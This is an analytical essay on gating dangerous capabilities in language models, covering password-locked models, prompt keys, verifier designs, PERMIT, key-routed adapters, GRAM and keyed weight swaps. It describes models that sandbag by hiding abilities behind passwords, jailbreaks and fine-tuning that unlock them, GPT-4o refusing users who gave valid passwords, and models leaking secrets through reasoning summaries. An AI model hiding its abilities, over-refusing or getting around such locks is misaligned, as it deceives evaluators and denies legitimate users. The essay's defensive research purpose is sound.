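Much of what we know about the strength of these locks comes from people who built them to break them. AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, and a model that hid an ability could pass such a test. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether fine-tuning would bring out a hidden ability, so they needed models with abilities they had hidden themselves.

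A password-locked model performs well when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. The training set has two halves:

$$
D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\, y_{\text{weak}})\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\; y_{\text{strong}})\}.
$$

For each problem $x$, the model learns to give the weaker model's answer $y_{\text{weak}}$ without the password, and the strong answer $y_{\text{strong}}$ when the password comes before and after the problem. Greenblatt and colleagues put a wrong password on 80% of the weak examples so that other added text wouldn't unlock the model.

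This is the same conditional structure as SudoLM's, except that the model gives a poor answer where SudoLM refuses. A poor answer is harder to notice, since a user who gets a refusal at least knows that the model is withholding something. In research on backdoors, the trigger usually produces bad behaviour that the researchers want to remove, whereas in this experiment it produces an ability that they want to bring out without knowing the trigger.

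The attempt to unlock the models consisted of fine-tuning them on correct solutions, with no password anywhere in the data.

| Task | Locked model | Weaker model it imitates | What fine-tuning recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Nearly all; one example was often enough for most of it |
| Competition mathematics | DeepSeek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Nearly all; one example was often enough for most of it |
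| Explaining errors in code | DeepSeek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | A good deal from few examples, but well short of the level with the password |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Most, after a few hundred examples |

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU took more examples because its answers are a single letter. A full solution to a programming problem contains far more information about how a competent model would respond and is harder to memorise without learning anything general.

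More surprisingly, unlocking one ability often unlocked others. Fine-tuning a model on 512 examples from one area, such as one branch of mathematics, usually restored its performance in the other locked areas about as well as if the examples had covered all of them. This happened even when each area had its own password, though the evidence there is weaker, since those locks were worse to begin with. The models performed better without the password and worse with it. Still, giving each role its own key may not protect each role's abilities independently, because an attacker might unlock the most dangerous area with examples from the least dangerous one.

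Keeping the password secret made no difference to this. One variant had no password, and the model instead solved problems well in English and badly in Spanish, or the reverse. A few examples unlocked it just as easily.

An attacker may not have correct solutions to train on. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining errors. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that almost none of its attempts were correct. It also failed on a model that had learned to output random tokens when locked. A model that always refuses would probably be difficult for the same reason, since no refusal is closer to a correct answer than another.

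A small experiment suggests that adding these locks late, as a thin layer on top of a finished model, only partly explains why they open easily. Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny networks of 18 million parameters on a toy task, locking some of them from the start of training. Those networks needed two to four times as much data to unlock than those locked later, but that was still not very much.

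### Do the results hold for newer models?

Fine-tuning can also get past a plain password lock in a larger model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, used Llama-3.3-70B, which is about ten times the size of the models in the original experiments. One team prepared five models, two of which were password-locked, and another tried to identify the locked ones without the password. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internals, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. Once the rules allowed fine-tuning, training on a single worked example was enough to recover the full locked performance on the task it came from.

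How much training on one task improved performance on others depended on how much the researchers had locked. One model underperformed on many kinds of task. Training it on one science example raised its score on a set of computer-security challenges by 17 percentage points, and similar examples helped on most of the other tasks. The second model underperformed only on the security challenges. Examples from other tasks did not raise its security score, but one security example raised it by 35 points. The password raised that score by only 13 points, so the training must have done more than remove the restriction.

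This qualifies the earlier finding about separate passwords. Greenblatt and colleagues saw recovery spread only between areas they had locked. In the selectively locked model, the other tasks were mostly open already, so training on an example from one of them did little to change how the lock worked. If this explanation is right, a gate around one narrow subject is safer against fine-tuning than gates around many subjects, because the attacker would have to supply a correct example of the restricted material.

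*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) suggests why recovery can spread. The researchers locked eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy. (A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than it had with the password.) Inside the models, the lock behaved much like a switch. As the researchers moved one internal quantity from its locked value towards its unlocked value, accuracy stayed low, jumped at a threshold and then levelled off.

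Setting this quantity directly at a handful of layers recovered 94% to 101% of the gap without any fine-tuning. In a model locked on both school science and hazardous biology, the quantity measured on the science questions also unlocked the biology. The switch seems to encode that the model is withholding something, but not which subject.

This method is of limited use to an attacker who has the weights but no key. It requires access to the model's internal computations, and its best results relied on observing the model after the researchers had unlocked it with the password. In a test on hazardous knowledge, a version that never used the password recovered only about 28% of the gap. Such an attacker would do better with ordinary fine-tuning.

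Researchers still treat the password as the reliable way to bring out a locked model's hidden abilities. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses password-locked models as a benchmark for other methods, because the password restores the original model's performance almost perfectly.

### Which attackers can use this?

Only attackers who can train the model or alter its internals can recover an ability in these ways, which, as He and colleagues point out, rules out someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model. The fine-tuning results are also weak evidence of how well a lock resists that person. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models from jailbreaks, and consider them a poor test of attacks that rely on wording. Someone who steals the key can unlock the ability without fine-tuning.

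The results matter a great deal for anyone who has the weights. They also matter for customers of a fine-tuning service, but there the company can screen the examples that customers upload, test each tuned copy before releasing it, or not offer fine-tuning on a gated model. Screening would be harder if one harmful example in a large, harmless dataset were enough. The experiments don't settle whether it would be, because the researchers trained on their examples repeatedly and without mixing them into a large amount of unrelated data.

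Ordinary refusal training has the same weakness. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning undid a model's safety training. Replacing a blanket refusal with a prompt key therefore probably changes little for an attacker who has the weights. None of these experiments trained the same model both ways and compared how many fine-tuning examples it took to unlock each version, so we can't say which is easier to unlock.

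However, a gated model and one trained to refuse may not be unlocked in the same way. Taylor and colleagues trained their locked models to comply with harmful requests, a standard way to remove refusals. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the hidden performance did not come back, and the models got worse on most tasks. These models had learned to imitate a weaker model rather than to refuse, so removing refusals left the lock in place. SudoLM's lock is a refusal, so it would probably be more vulnerable to this training.

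Developers can also make a lock much harder to remove by fine-tuning. Le and colleagues added a defence that scrambles the model's internal processing whenever the password is absent. Fine-tuning then recovered at most 19% of the gap, while accuracy with the password stayed within four percentage points of the original model's.

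## Should the model check the key, or the service around it?

With a prompt key, the model has to decide both whether the key is genuine and whether the question needs one. An attacker without a key can try to guess it or look for wording that gets the answer without it. A long key makes guessing hopeless but has no effect on the search for such wording.

### Guessing the key

SudoLM's key consists of ten random tokens. If the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, as Llama 2's does, the number of possible keys is

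$$
32{,}000^{10} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{45} \approx 2^{150}.
$$

Security engineers would call this a 150-bit key. An attacker trying a billion keys a second would need more than $10^{28}$ years to try them all.

This assumes that the model accepts only the exact key, but a model that has learned to recognise a key might also respond to similar ones. If each correct token made the model slightly more willing to answer, an attacker could work out the tokens one at a time, in at most 320,000 guesses.

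Liu and colleagues tested guessing with ten random wrong keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens). The models refused every restricted question, and the researchers conclude that only an exact match works. Thirty random keys can't establish that, because a random key almost never has even one token in common with the real key at the same position, so the test included no near misses. And even if one random key in ten unlocked the model, thirty failures in a row would happen about 4% of the time.

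The result is also hard to reconcile with SudoLM's other scores. Those imply that Llama-2-7B answered 17% of the locked-author questions without a key, yet it answered none with a wrong key. Perhaps a meaningless string in the system prompt makes the model more likely to refuse, in which case an attacker would do better to leave the key out.

A jailbreak tries to unlock the model without the key, as He and colleagues' attacks on password locks did, so a twenty-token key protects against jailbreaks no better than a ten-token one.

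### Can a model apply a password rule?

SudoLM's model has to learn its rule from thousands of examples. A capable model might do better with a simple rule stated plainly in the prompt. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tests this with PasswordEval, a benchmark of 500 scenarios written by GPT-4o. Each scenario's system prompt contains a password, confidential information (such as the secret ingredient of a prize-winning dish) and an instruction to reveal the information only to someone who gives the password.

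Each scenario has two requests, one with the right password and one without it. The first accuracy measure is the share of unauthorised requests where the reply contains neither the information nor the password. The second is the share of authorised requests where the reply contains the information. A gate has to do well on both, since a model that refused every request would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

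Sam and colleagues then repeated the test with a fixed jailbreak text wrapped around every request, including the authorised ones.

| Model | Withheld correctly | Answered correctly | Withheld under jailbreak | Answered under jailbreak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 83.4% | 100% | 37.8% |
| o3 | 100% | 90.2% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 95.4% | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 94.8% | 40.4% | 95.8% |
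| Llama-3 8B | 99.4% | 58.4% | 50.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 85.8% | 88.0% | 11.8% | 85.0% |

Without the jailbreak, GPT-4o never leaked anything, but it refused one in six users who had the password. One of these users gave the correct phrase and added that they believed it was right. A string comparison would have ignored the extra words.

Under the jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-3 8B gave the information or the password to most unauthorised users. GPT-4o still withheld everything from them, but it also refused most authorised users, even though their passwords were still valid. Sam and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained its models to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak. If so, GPT-4o was responding to the jailbreak, and its perfect withholding score is weak evidence that it was checking the password.

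The researchers also tried two automated methods that search for effective attack wording. These mostly did less damage than the fixed text. But they developed the attacks on Llama-3 8B and reused them on the other models, so a search aimed at GPT-4o or Gemini might have done more damage.

The scoring counts only exact matches, so a reply that paraphrases the secret is scored as withholding it from an unauthorised user, or as failing to answer an authorised one. The prompts also included worked examples of the right behaviour, which reduced needless refusals by the GPT models. Without the examples, those models would probably turn away more authorised users.

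A harder version of the test required up to ten passwords in a fixed order. In the unauthorised conversations, only one password was wrong, sometimes by a slight misspelling. Accuracy generally fell as the number of passwords grew, although Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to do well. Ordinary software can check ten passwords as easily as one.

### When the reasoning contains the password

In PasswordEval, letting models write out intermediate reasoning before they replied made little consistent difference to how well they applied the rule. With reasoning switched on, Qwen-3 14B answered 91.6% of authorised requests, up from 88.6%, but Qwen-3 8B's accuracy fell by more than seven points and it leaked the password more often.

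Reasoning also created a new way for secrets to leak. In one scenario, a user asked for a confidential campfire story and said they had forgotten the password. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused. But the API also returned a summary of the model's reasoning, which contained the story's title and the password, so anyone who could read the summary could use the password next time. Sam and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning summaries often leaked secrets, even though its final replies almost never did. They couldn't check o3 and o4-mini for this because OpenAI's API doesn't show those models' reasoning.

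A company can hide the reasoning from users, but the leak is possible only because the prompt contains the password. If the service checks the password before calling the model, it can leave the password out of every prompt and the secret out of prompts from unauthorised users. Sam and colleagues recommend such external checks and suggest that perhaps models shouldn't have access to confidential information at all.

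All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced them, so the table doesn't show current failure rates. Newer models may well apply the rule much more reliably, but their developers would still have to retest them after each update and against each new kind of jailbreak, which a string comparison doesn't require.

### Does a second model help?

Real permissions are usually more complicated than a single password. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* tests such permissions on models that turn plain-English questions into database queries. The researchers gave each database four roles, ranging from one that could read everything to one that could read only a few non-sensitive tables. If a role can read the student table but not its email column, the model should refuse that role's questions about students' email addresses.

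They compared three designs. In the first, the model checks the permissions and writes the query in response to a single prompt. In the second, one model writes the query and another compares it with the access policy. In the third, they fine-tuned the model on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. The table gives F1 scores for refusals, which combine the share of refusals that were justified with the share of forbidden requests that the system refused. A perfect score is 1. Spider and BIRD are collections of databases, and BIRD's databases are larger and have longer policies.

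| Model | One prompt, Spider | Verifier, Spider | Fine-tuned, Spider | One prompt, BIRD | Verifier, BIRD | Fine-tuned, BIRD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | – | 0.701 | 0.852 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.832 | 0.883 | – | 0.757 | 0.851 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.878 | 0.633 | 0.839 | 0.646 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.552 | 0.816 | 0.663 |

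The verifier raised every score, but much of the gain for the small models seems to come from having a better judge, since GPT-4o-mini appears to have done the verifying in every row. When Llama 3.1 verified its own queries on Spider, it scored 0.656, lower than its score with one prompt. Splitting the work between two models therefore doesn't guarantee a better check.

Fine-tuning gave the best result on Spider, the source of the training examples. On BIRD, the fine-tuned models did far worse than the verifier. What they had learned about permissions didn't transfer well to unfamiliar databases and longer policies.

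Long policies were a problem for every design. When GPT-4o-mini both wrote and verified the queries on BIRD, its score fell from 0.904 with short policies to 0.690 with long ones, which averaged about 22,700 characters. The reported rate of wrongly permitted requests rose from 5.5% to 33%. These rates may be mislabelled, because the same results also report that the system caught 97% of forbidden requests under long policies, which is incompatible with wrongly permitting 33% of them.

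Some failures were odder. Mistral 7B occasionally wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query anyway.

The researchers used an ordinary program, not a language model, to identify forbidden requests. It compared the tables and columns each question required with the role's permissions. A real database can apply the same rules when a query runs. If the model misunderstands the question, the user may get a wrong answer or an error message, but the database still won't return a forbidden column. The experiment shows how well models reason about permissions, but a company with this problem should let the database enforce them.

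An exact check is possible here because a database query names everything it touches. Most requests to a chatbot don't, and no program could list the "columns" that a question about viral surface proteins would touch. In a separate test on workplace requests in ordinary language, GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether to grant full, partial or no access. With a verifier, its average F1 score was 0.379 on the easy cases and 0.253 on the hard ones.

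### Telling the model who is asking

Liu and colleagues make a reasonable argument for involving the model in access control. If an outside module filters the answers of a model that knows nothing about permissions, each answer may mix public and restricted material. The module might then have to block every answer, even when public knowledge would have been enough. A model that knows the user's permissions could leave the restricted part out of its answer.

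This is an argument against relying on an output filter alone. The model still doesn't have to verify permissions itself, because the service can do that and pass on the result. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such an arrangement on hospital records, with four staff roles and four permission levels. The prompt contained the whole record, including fields the user wasn't allowed to see. Without permission rules, Llama 3.1 8B disclosed restricted details in 96.8% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 97.0%. Putting the rules in the system prompt reduced these rates to 9.0% and 42.2%, respectively.

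In the PERMIT design, the system supplies the permission level $k$ separately from the text. The level selects a small set of trained parameters, $W_k$ and $b_k$, which adjust the model's internal state $h$ as it writes:

$$
h' = h + \alpha R^{\top}\big(W_k R h + b_k - R h\big).
$$

The matrix $R$ picks out a few directions in the internal state that vary with permissions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. A user who types that they are an administrator doesn't change $k$. Disclosure fell to 0.0% for Llama and 2.5% for Qwen, and Llama's answers kept nearly as much of the permitted information as they did with the rules in the prompt.

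When Sun and colleagues added attacks that told Llama to ignore its rules or treat the user as an administrator, it disclosed restricted details in 14.0% of cases with the prompt rules and 1.0% with PERMIT. PERMIT can still fail because the choice of $k$ is exact but the model's response to it is learned, and Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. They describe the method as a way to strengthen existing access controls, not replace them. Where a record has clearly labelled fields, software could instead delete the restricted ones before the model reads it.

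### A perfect router

If a model's learned enforcement can fail, a service could instead give authorised and unauthorised users different weights. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, do this with adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to an unchanged base model. Their system is called LOCKET, as is an unrelated design by He and colleagues. They train one adapter on the original private documents and another on the same documents with names and other personal details masked. The key determines which adapter generates the reply.

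The key goes first in the prompt, as a single special token. A small trained network, the router, reads the base model's internal state at that position and picks an adapter. The system then deletes the key and generates the reply. In models of this type, the state at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so for a key $\lambda$ straight after the standard start marker,

$$
h_1 = g(\text{start}, \lambda), \qquad \text{adapter} = \arg\max_i\, p_i(h_1).
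$$

The user's question doesn't appear in either expression, so nothing in the question, including a jailbreak, can change which adapter the router selects. SudoLM lacks this separation because its response depends on both the key and the question.

The router is still a trained network, so we can't tell from this argument which first tokens it will accept. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tried all 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary of Llama-3.2-1B, and only the key selected the unmasked adapter. Testing every possible input makes a learned component about as trustworthy as a lookup, but only for the model and key tested. They recommend repeating the test before each release.

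They also ran 3,922 prompts with jailbreaks, altered keys and genuine keys in the wrong place, and the router chose correctly every time. This is weaker evidence than 3,922 different tests would be, because the router sees only the first position, so most of the prompts repeat a handful of tests with different text attached.

The key string has 20 random letters and digits, or about 119 bits, which is too many to guess if users can only send text. It would not protect an interface that accepted token numbers directly, because the whole key is a single token in a vocabulary of 128,259, and an attacker could try them all.

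An ordinary lookup table could make the same choice as the router without training or exhaustive testing, so it's hard to see what the router adds. Shaaban and Elmahallawy present the router as a complement to conventional permission checks, which can run before it.

### What leaks after correct routing

The perfect scores show that users without the key get the masked adapter, but not how much that adapter reveals. The results below are for Llama-3.2-1B and a collection of cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

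| Attack | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---:|---:|
| Picks the right name from 50 candidates | 29.4% | 11.8% |
| Personal details recovered from 15,000 generated texts | 46 | 3 |
| Tells whether a document was in the training data (0.5 is guessing) | 0.689 | 0.628 |
| The same, with a differentially private adapter for users without the key | 0.689 | 0.503 |

Random guessing among 50 names would succeed 2% of the time. Some of the gap between that and 11.8% may come from clues in the surrounding text rather than leakage from the private documents. The third row is more troubling because masking the names barely reduced an attacker's ability to tell which cases the adapter had trained on. The adapter had still learned the rest of each document. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one document can affect the weights, made the attack no better than guessing,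 while the routing was perfect in both cases.

Results also varied between models. Qwen3-8B, trained on Yelp reviews, reproduced 4.8% of the reviews' personal details with the key and still reproduced 2.1% without it.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy leave some attacks for later work, including adaptive searches for inputs that fool the router and attempts to recover the key from the model's behaviour. They tested the design with personal data on models of one to eight billion parameters. It may be less useful for restricting dangerous capabilities, because an adapter can withhold only what its own training added, and the base model may already have learned hazardous material such as virology.

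### What software can decide exactly

A service can determine exactly whether a key is on its list, whether it has expired and which role it belongs to. The service should make these checks itself, because a model is less reliable at them and may reveal the key. The service can also determine exactly whether a request is restricted when the restricted items have labels, as database columns do. For open-ended text, that decision requires judgement, even if the service uses a classifier outside the model.

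Suppose a gate mistakes an unauthorised user for an authorised one with probability $a$, and mistakes a restricted request for an ordinary one with probability $m$. If the two mistakes are independent, the chance that the user gets through is

$$
a + (1 - a)\,m.
$$

With invented values of 10% for $a$ and 5% for $m$, that comes to 14.5%. Moving the key check into software reduces $a$ to practically zero for anyone without a valid key, but $m$ stays at 5%. An attacker can also reword a request and try again.

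If a company required a biosafety certificate for every use of its model, it would never have to decide whether a question about surface proteins was restricted, but people without a certificate couldn't use the model even for help with their French. Requiring the certificate only for biology questions affects far fewer people, but the service then has to recognise biology questions that an attacker has disguised as something else.

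## Can the capability be taken out of the model for users without a key?

A disguised biology question does harm only if the model can answer it. Suppose a company gave people without a certificate a version of the model that had learned very little virology. They could still get help with French, and the service could choose the version by looking up the account, without working out what each question was really about. A jailbreak might stop that version from refusing questions about viral surface proteins, but its answers would be poor.

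The simplest way to make a version without the capability is data filtering, in which the developer leaves virology texts out of the training data. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which takes much more work than getting it to stop refusing. Roland and colleagues use filtering as the standard for judging their own design. Filtering requires a separate training run for every combination of permitted subjects. Post-hoc unlearning takes less computation because the developer trains one model on everything, then adjusts its weights to make it perform badly on the unwanted subject. Roland and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on a few examples quickly restored the knowledge.

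Three designs from 2026 aim to make one set of weights work like several filtered models. The developer can give each subject its own module, hide a capability in an arrangement of the weights that only the key reveals, or turn down the parts of the network that a subject depends on most.

### A module for each subject

Roland and colleagues call their design gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Ordinary training takes a batch of text, calculates how a small change to each parameter would improve the model's predictions of that text (the gradient), and changes all the parameters accordingly. Gradient routing uses a label on the batch to decide which parameters may change.

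A batch of virology papers always changes the virology module, but it changes the shared parameters only with probability $p$, which was 0.5 in the main experiment. A batch of general text always changes the shared parameters. One time in five, training also switches on a randomly chosen module for these batches, so that the shared parameters learn to work with or without the modules.

To measure what a model knows about a subject, Roland and colleagues start from its loss, which is a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. They convert the loss into a compute ratio by comparing it with the progress of an ordinary model trained on all the data. If $L_i(s)$ is the ordinary model's loss on subject $i$ after $s$ training steps, $\ell_i^{\text{ord}}$ is its final loss, and $\ell_i$ is the gated model's loss, then

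$$
\text{CR}_i = \frac{L_i^{-1}(\ell_i)}{L_i^{-1}(\ell_i^{\text{ord}})}.
$$

A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the gated model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. The ratio should be about 1 for permitted subjects and as low as possible for withheld ones. Even a filtered model scores far above 0 on a withheld subject such as virology, because its knowledge of general English and science helps it predict a virology paper.

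The ratio can make a modest difference look large. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so the last 40% of training improves predictions much less than the first 40% does. If the part of the loss that training can remove shrank in proportion to $s^{-0.3}$ (a rate chosen for illustration), a model with a ratio of 0.6 would have only 17% more of that loss left than the ordinary model.

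### Aliens and robots

Roland and colleagues first tried the method on children's stories, with models of 26 million parameters. The collection covers 48 topics, and they restricted four, including alien encounters. In one example, the models continued a story in which Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring sound. With the alien module on, he finds a small, glowing alien in his yard, and with it off, he sees tiny robots working in the fields. The robot story is coherent, and a reader wouldn't know anything was missing.

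The table gives compute ratios for GRAM, filtering, and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. The last column shows the ratio after an attacker has fine-tuned the model on 128 passages from each withheld topic.

| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Withheld topics | Withheld topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
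| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM did about as well as filtering. Unlearning did less to begin with, and fine-tuning reversed almost all of it.

Lowering $p$ removes the capability more cleanly but makes the model perform worse for authorised users. When restricted stories never changed the shared parameters ($p = 0$), the ratio was 0.69 for withheld topics and 0.88 for permitted topics. When they always did ($p = 1$), the ratios were 0.89 and 1.04.

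### Real dual-use subjects

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and the four real fields mentioned earlier, with Lisp as the niche programming language. The models trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens from each field. The general text included scientific papers in the same format as the restricted ones, so a low score on virology would reflect missing knowledge of virology rather than unfamiliarity with the format.

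Filtering required five models, one trained on general text alone and one for each field. GRAM's results were close to theirs on general text, permitted fields and withheld fields, with a fifth of the training compute. Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from a withheld field, about 1.3% of that field's training text, going over them up to 200 times and keeping the best result. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. MaxEnt suppressed the withheld fields at first, but fine-tuning undid most of its effect.

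Unlearning starts with a model that has learned virology throughout its weights, and fine-tuning results suggest that much of the knowledge remains afterwards. With GRAM, an attacker who has only the shared parameters seems to face nearly as much work as one who starts with a filtered model.

A simpler method did equally well in this test. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text, froze it, and then trained a separate adapter for each field. But the adapters interfered with each other, and the model did worse in every field when all four were on. GRAM's virology score stayed the same whether or not the other modules were on. Its four modules can therefore be used in any of 16 combinations, so a company could serve a user with credentials in both virology and cybersecurity.

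### When half the labels are missing

Both filtering and GRAM need labelled training data, and web text rarely comes with labels for virology. Roland and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels on models with 400 million parameters by removing the labels from half the data. Filtering treated the unlabelled half as general text, while GRAM ran and trained every module on it, along with the shared parameters.

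With all the restricted fields withheld, GRAM's compute ratio on them was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, scoring 0.96 compared with 0.99 for the other two.

Filtering did badly because the unlabelled virology papers trained parameters that everyone uses. Roland and colleagues think GRAM benefited from absorption. Once the labelled papers have made one module good at virology, the unlabelled papers mostly adjust that module too, because the model already relies mainly on it to predict their text. They haven't confirmed this explanation.

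The experiment tested missing labels but not wrong ones. GRAM could handle the unlabelled text differently because that text was identifiable as unlabelled. A virology paper that a classifier had mislabelled as general text would always train the shared parameters, along with at most one randomly chosen module. A developer who relied on a classifier for labels would need to test that case separately.

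### Does GRAM work in larger models?

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between permitted and withheld fields widened with model size for both filtering and GRAM, and GRAM stayed close to filtering. One likely reason is that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more that is specific to virology and so lose more when they can't learn from virology papers.

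Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with model size, but the test became easier to pass because the attacker always had about half a million tokens while the amount of training text grew with the model. By my arithmetic, the attacker's data equalled about 22% of a field's training text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. A real attacker might well collect more data for a more capable model.

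The results for the models with 2 and 5 billion parameters come from single training runs. The largest model also did better than expected on permitted text, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in how they accumulated gradients at that size.

The researchers acknowledge two limits that are particularly important for gating. Some capabilities, perhaps including general biology and virology, may be too entangled for any method to separate. They also tested the models straight after general training, without teaching them to follow instructions or hold a conversation. That later training could strengthen or erode the separation.

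Roland and colleagues argue that removing capabilities gives stronger assurance against jailbreaks than filters or trained refusals do. This is reasonable to the extent that the knowledge is gone. However, they measured how well the models predicted text, and didn't attempt jailbreaks or test whether the models could help with a practical task.

### A key that rearranges the weights

A company could delete the virology module before publishing a GRAM model, so that people who downloaded the file could not switch the module on. But it would have to send the module itself to each authorised user. El Feghali and colleagues instead publish all the parameters and make the key a short list of swaps. They calculate that the key for a 100-billion-parameter model would take up about 266 kilobytes. An adapter of the size that matched the key's performance in a small model would take up 1.9 gigabytes.

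In this design, called a tiered language model, each swap exchanges two attention heads or two neurons in different layers. Attention heads pick out the earlier words that matter for the next prediction. Swapping components in a finished model breaks it, because each layer depends on the right inputs from the layers before it. The developer therefore has to train the public and keyed arrangements together from the start.

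During general training, the swappable 5% of the parameters learn only from the keyed arrangement's mistakes, while the other 95% learn from both arrangements. This pushes the public model to rely on the 95%, so later changes to the rest should affect it less. The developer then freezes the 95% and trains the swappable parameters $\theta_S$ on the private material, using the keyed arrangement:

$$
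\mathcal{L}(\theta_S) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{private}}(\theta_S) + \beta\, \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{public}}^{\text{before}} \,\|\, p_{\text{public}}^{\text{now}}\big).
$$

The first term falls as the keyed model improves on the private material. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so the second term penalises changes in the public model's predictions of ordinary text. The weight $\beta$ was 0.1.

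With 650 million parameters, the keyed model steadily improved on Spanish over four billion tokens of training, while the public model didn't improve at all. Both kept their English. In a separate test of instruction-following, the keyed model's win rate against reference answers rose from about 50% to over 85%, and the public model's fell to about 15%. The developer can keep the overhead during general training to about 5% by training the keyed arrangement on only one step in twenty.

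Spanish is a convenient test because the public model's training text was in English. Virology would be harder because general web text would teach the public model some of it, and the key can't lock away what that model has already learned. A developer would still have to filter the general training data first.

### Can an attacker recover the private knowledge?

El Feghali and colleagues tested attacks on a 180-million-parameter model that had memorised 400 invented biographies, each giving a person's age, profession, hobby and salary. The model recalled every fact with the key and none without it.

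In the first attack, the attacker had the public file and 200 of the 400 biographies, but no key. They fine-tuned the public model on those 200 until it could recall them perfectly, and continued for 100 passes through the data. The model still recalled nothing from the other 200. Models that had never been trained on any of the biographies did just as badly.

El Feghali and colleagues contrast this with password-locked models, where a few examples can restore most of a hidden ability. But the two tests aren't directly comparable, because a worked solution to one mathematics problem teaches a model something about solving the next. El Feghali's team chose their invented people's details at random and used each profession, hobby and salary only once, so one person's salary doesn't help a model work out another's. In that test, the attacker's examples could help only by making the hidden memories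 accessible.

That is still worth testing, because the result could have been different. In the earlier password experiments, a few hundred examples restored most of a model's general knowledge, even though the answer to one factual question often has little to do with the answer to another. The biography result is therefore decent evidence that fine-tuning the public arrangement doesn't easily expose stored facts.

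We can conclude much less about skills than about facts, because an attacker can also teach the model skills from scratch. To test Spanish, researchers could fine-tune the public version of the tiered model on a small amount of Spanish text, then do the same to a model that had never received private Spanish training. If the tiered model learned faster, the attacker would be benefiting from some of the locked ability. El Feghali and colleagues didn't try any of their attacks on Spanish or instruction-following. Dangerous virology involves both facts and skills, so a developer would need to test for both.

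Another attack used randomly chosen swaps from the correct key. Recall stayed close to zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps, then rose steeply.

This is encouraging, but the test attacker only applied the fragment and looked for biographies. A real attacker could start from the fragment and search for the missing swaps. That attacker might not need private data to check each guess, because training also makes the keyed arrangement good at ordinary English. A correct swap could improve the model's predictions of English well before the model could recall a biography. El Feghali and colleagues say they haven't tested structured searches of this kind, and they offer no cryptographic proof of security.

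The weights also contain clues to the key. Private training changes the typical size of the swappable parameters, and a simple test based on size identified them with an F1 score of about 0.54. An attacker would still have to work out which component swaps with which, but could search a smaller part of the model. The number of possible permutations therefore overstates how hard the key is to find.

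### A different setting for each user

GRAM and tiered models both have to be trained from scratch. Rauba and colleagues adapt an existing model instead. They define a user's privilege as the range of internal computations that the model can perform for that user, and they reduce it by simplifying the model's weight matrices. Their method replaces a matrix $W$ with a sum of simple pieces and keeps only the first $g$ of them:

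$$
W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} b_i a_i^{\top}.
$$

The number $g$ is called the rank. At the maximum rank, the sum is close to the original matrix. A lower rank drops the last pieces and narrows the range of outputs the layer can produce. The settings are nested, since a layer with twenty pieces can compute anything it could compute with ten. Rauba and colleagues then train the model at the maximum rank and at randomly chosen lower ranks, so it remains usable at each.

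Lowering the rank in Pythia-1B, an open-weight model, hurt performance more on difficult bracket-matching problems than on easy ones. Lowering it in selected layers of the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B reduced accuracy in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, with little damage to other subjects. Rauba and colleagues warn that different prompts or fine-tuning may restore suppressed capabilities.

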